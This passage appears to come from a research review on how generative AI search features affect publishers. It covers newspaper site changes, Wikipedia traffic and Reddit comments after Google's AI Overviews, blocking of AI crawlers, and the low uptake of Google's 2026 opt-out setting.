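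A citation of this kind does not necessarily mean a site has broken Google's spam policies. To enforce its rule on mass-produced pages, Google has to judge what a page adds for users, which it cannot do just by testing for AI writing.

Large newspapers do not seem to have responded to AI by publishing much more text. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared 30 newspaper sites with 100 large retail sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted elements in each page's code, such as those that mark articles, buttons and images. Relative to the retailers, the newspapers' article and section elements fell by 31%, while interactive elements rose by 68% and elements for advertising and targeting rose by 50%.

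The number of new addresses for text articles also fell moderately over the years, while the number for images rose. These measures are indirect, since a redesign can change a page's code without changing how much a newspaper writes. Still, they do not fit the simplest version of the game in which each publisher can enter several documents, where cheaper writing leads every publisher to add more copies. A newspaper has a reputation to protect and may gain little from near-identical pages. New sites without a reputation may behave differently, so the newspaper data are weak evidence of the total number of machine-written pages.

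Zhao and Berman interpret the changes as a shift to material that language models cannot easily reproduce. This is plausible, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that affected newspapers but not retailers after 2022. They also found no sign that newspapers had cut job postings for writers and editors more than postings for other roles.

### Wikipedia lost visits and Reddit gained comments

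*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits from search engines to the same Wikipedia articles in different languages between December 2023 and December 2024. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States before most of Europe. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. Each comparison covered about half a million articles.

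After the launch in May 2024, search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million fewer visits a month. These figures come from the October 2026 version of the study. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, and Peyronnet give a figure of about 15% for Wikipedia.

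Comparing the same article in two languages controls for changes in a subject's popularity everywhere, but not for events that affected only English-speaking readers. The result also depends on the comparison language. The fall was 16.5% when measured against Japanese articles over a shorter period, although the Japanese edition's readers differ more from the English edition's.

The estimate averages over many readers who never saw an overview, including those outside the United States and users of other search engines, so the loss on searches that did show one was probably larger. Wikipedia does not sell advertising or subscriptions, so commercial publishers may respond differently to lost traffic.

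Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on Reddit, where they followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. Google's AI Overviews can cite Reddit's general communities but not those marked as unsuitable for work, although ordinary search includes both. After Google extended the overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to those in the communities marked as unsuitable for work.

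The increase was 2.3 times as large in communities about opinions and experiences as in those about facts. A summary can replace a page that gives a date or a definition, but someone who wants advice may still want to read the discussion. The extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared when Google later introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions.

The Reddit result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of community would otherwise have followed the same trend. Google had already launched overviews in the United States three months before the date the study uses as the start of the change, so the earlier period also included them. Comments also measure participation rather than visits, so they could increase even if fewer people read Reddit's factual pages.

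### Blocking AI crawlers

A publisher can ask AI companies not to collect its pages by naming their crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Zhao and Berman found that about 75% of the 30 newspaper sites had done this at some point, mostly from mid-2023. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites and fewer than 10% of the top retailers had done so.

Sites that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks, compared with sites that blocked them later or never. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no sign of a loss.

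The timing of the blocks makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of sites that block with sites that do not. Traffic to the two groups had moved similarly before the blocks, and 19 of the 24 sites that blocked made no other changes to their robots.txt files around the same time. But only 24 sites blocked, and a newspaper could have changed its subscriptions or coverage in the same weeks.

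It is also unclear why blocking would reduce visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers that blocked crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting their sites directly. But blocking a training crawler removes nothing from a model that has already learned from the site. Lost links from chatbots don't explain the drop well either, since such links brought little traffic at the time. The study's analysis of blocking ends in May 2024, before AI Overviews, so its 7% is not an estimate of the visits a publisher would lose by leaving AI Overviews.

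### A free exit that few sites used

Until 2026, a site could keep its content out of AI Overviews only by giving up some or all of its traffic from ordinary search. After an order from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, Google introduced a separate setting and opened it to all websites on 31 August 2026. Google says that using it does not affect a site's position in ordinary results.

Liu tested whether sites used the new setting. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their ordinary rank but stopped appearing among an overview's sources. One company that had publicly announced its withdrawal showed this pattern. Before it withdrew, the overviews cited it on six of ten pages where it ranked in the top ten, compared with none of seven during its withdrawal.

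A week after the setting opened, more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites in one set of records that had already blocked AI crawlers were still being cited, although these sites had seemed the most likely to leave. A second dataset, covering 129,057 search terms, showed no rise by mid-November in the share of sites that went uncited. Among sites that blocked Google's AI training and appeared on only one results page, that share was 62% to 64% before the setting opened and 62% afterwards.

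These raw counts could miss a small withdrawal, because if 3% of those sites had left, the uncited share would have risen by only about one percentage point. Liu therefore also followed each site on the same search terms and compared it with sites that blocked no AI crawlers. With the influence of very large sites limited, overviews cited sites that blocked Google's AI training 1.1 percentage points more often after the change. If 3% of these sites had withdrawn, their citation rate would have fallen by about 1.3 points.

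These sites' citation rate had already been rising slightly relative to the others, so the increase does not mean that the setting helped them. If every observation counts equally, the estimate becomes a fall of 2.6 points, but a few very large sites account for that result. Overviews cited Amazon on 60% of its pages before the change, 25% in the first week after it and 37% in November. The citation rates of eBay and Home Depot, which had not blocked Google's AI training, fell about as much at first.

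Google therefore probably changed how it chose sources for shopping queries in September. Without a comparison group, a researcher could easily have mistaken that change for a withdrawal by Amazon. Anyone who judges a publisher's strategy from its rank or citations alone risks the same kind of mistake.

Few publishers withdraw, which makes sense if each considers only its own choice. A site that leaves loses the clicks from its citations, but the overview still appears with other sources and still reduces clicks on the site's ordinary listing. Publishers might do better if enough of them left together to make the overview worse or remove it, but no ordinary site can do that alone. Keinan and Ben-Porat's model of sharing with AI has the same structure.

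Other explanations fit the result. Publishers may be waiting to see what happens to those who leave first. Google also pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to AI answers, according to trade press reports cited by Liu. Eleven weeks is also a short time for a large company to change its policy. The result is consistent with Peyronnet's model of corpus erosion, in which publishers leave only once extraction is high enough and give up their search traffic when they do.

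The option to leave may help even publishers who never use it, because a publisher whose work is hard to replace can now threaten to withdraw without losing its place in ordinary search, and may be able to negotiate payment. The current setting applies to a whole domain, subdomain or directory. The UK regulator requires Google to offer control over individual pages by March 2027, which would let a publisher withhold its most valuable work and leave the rest available for citation.
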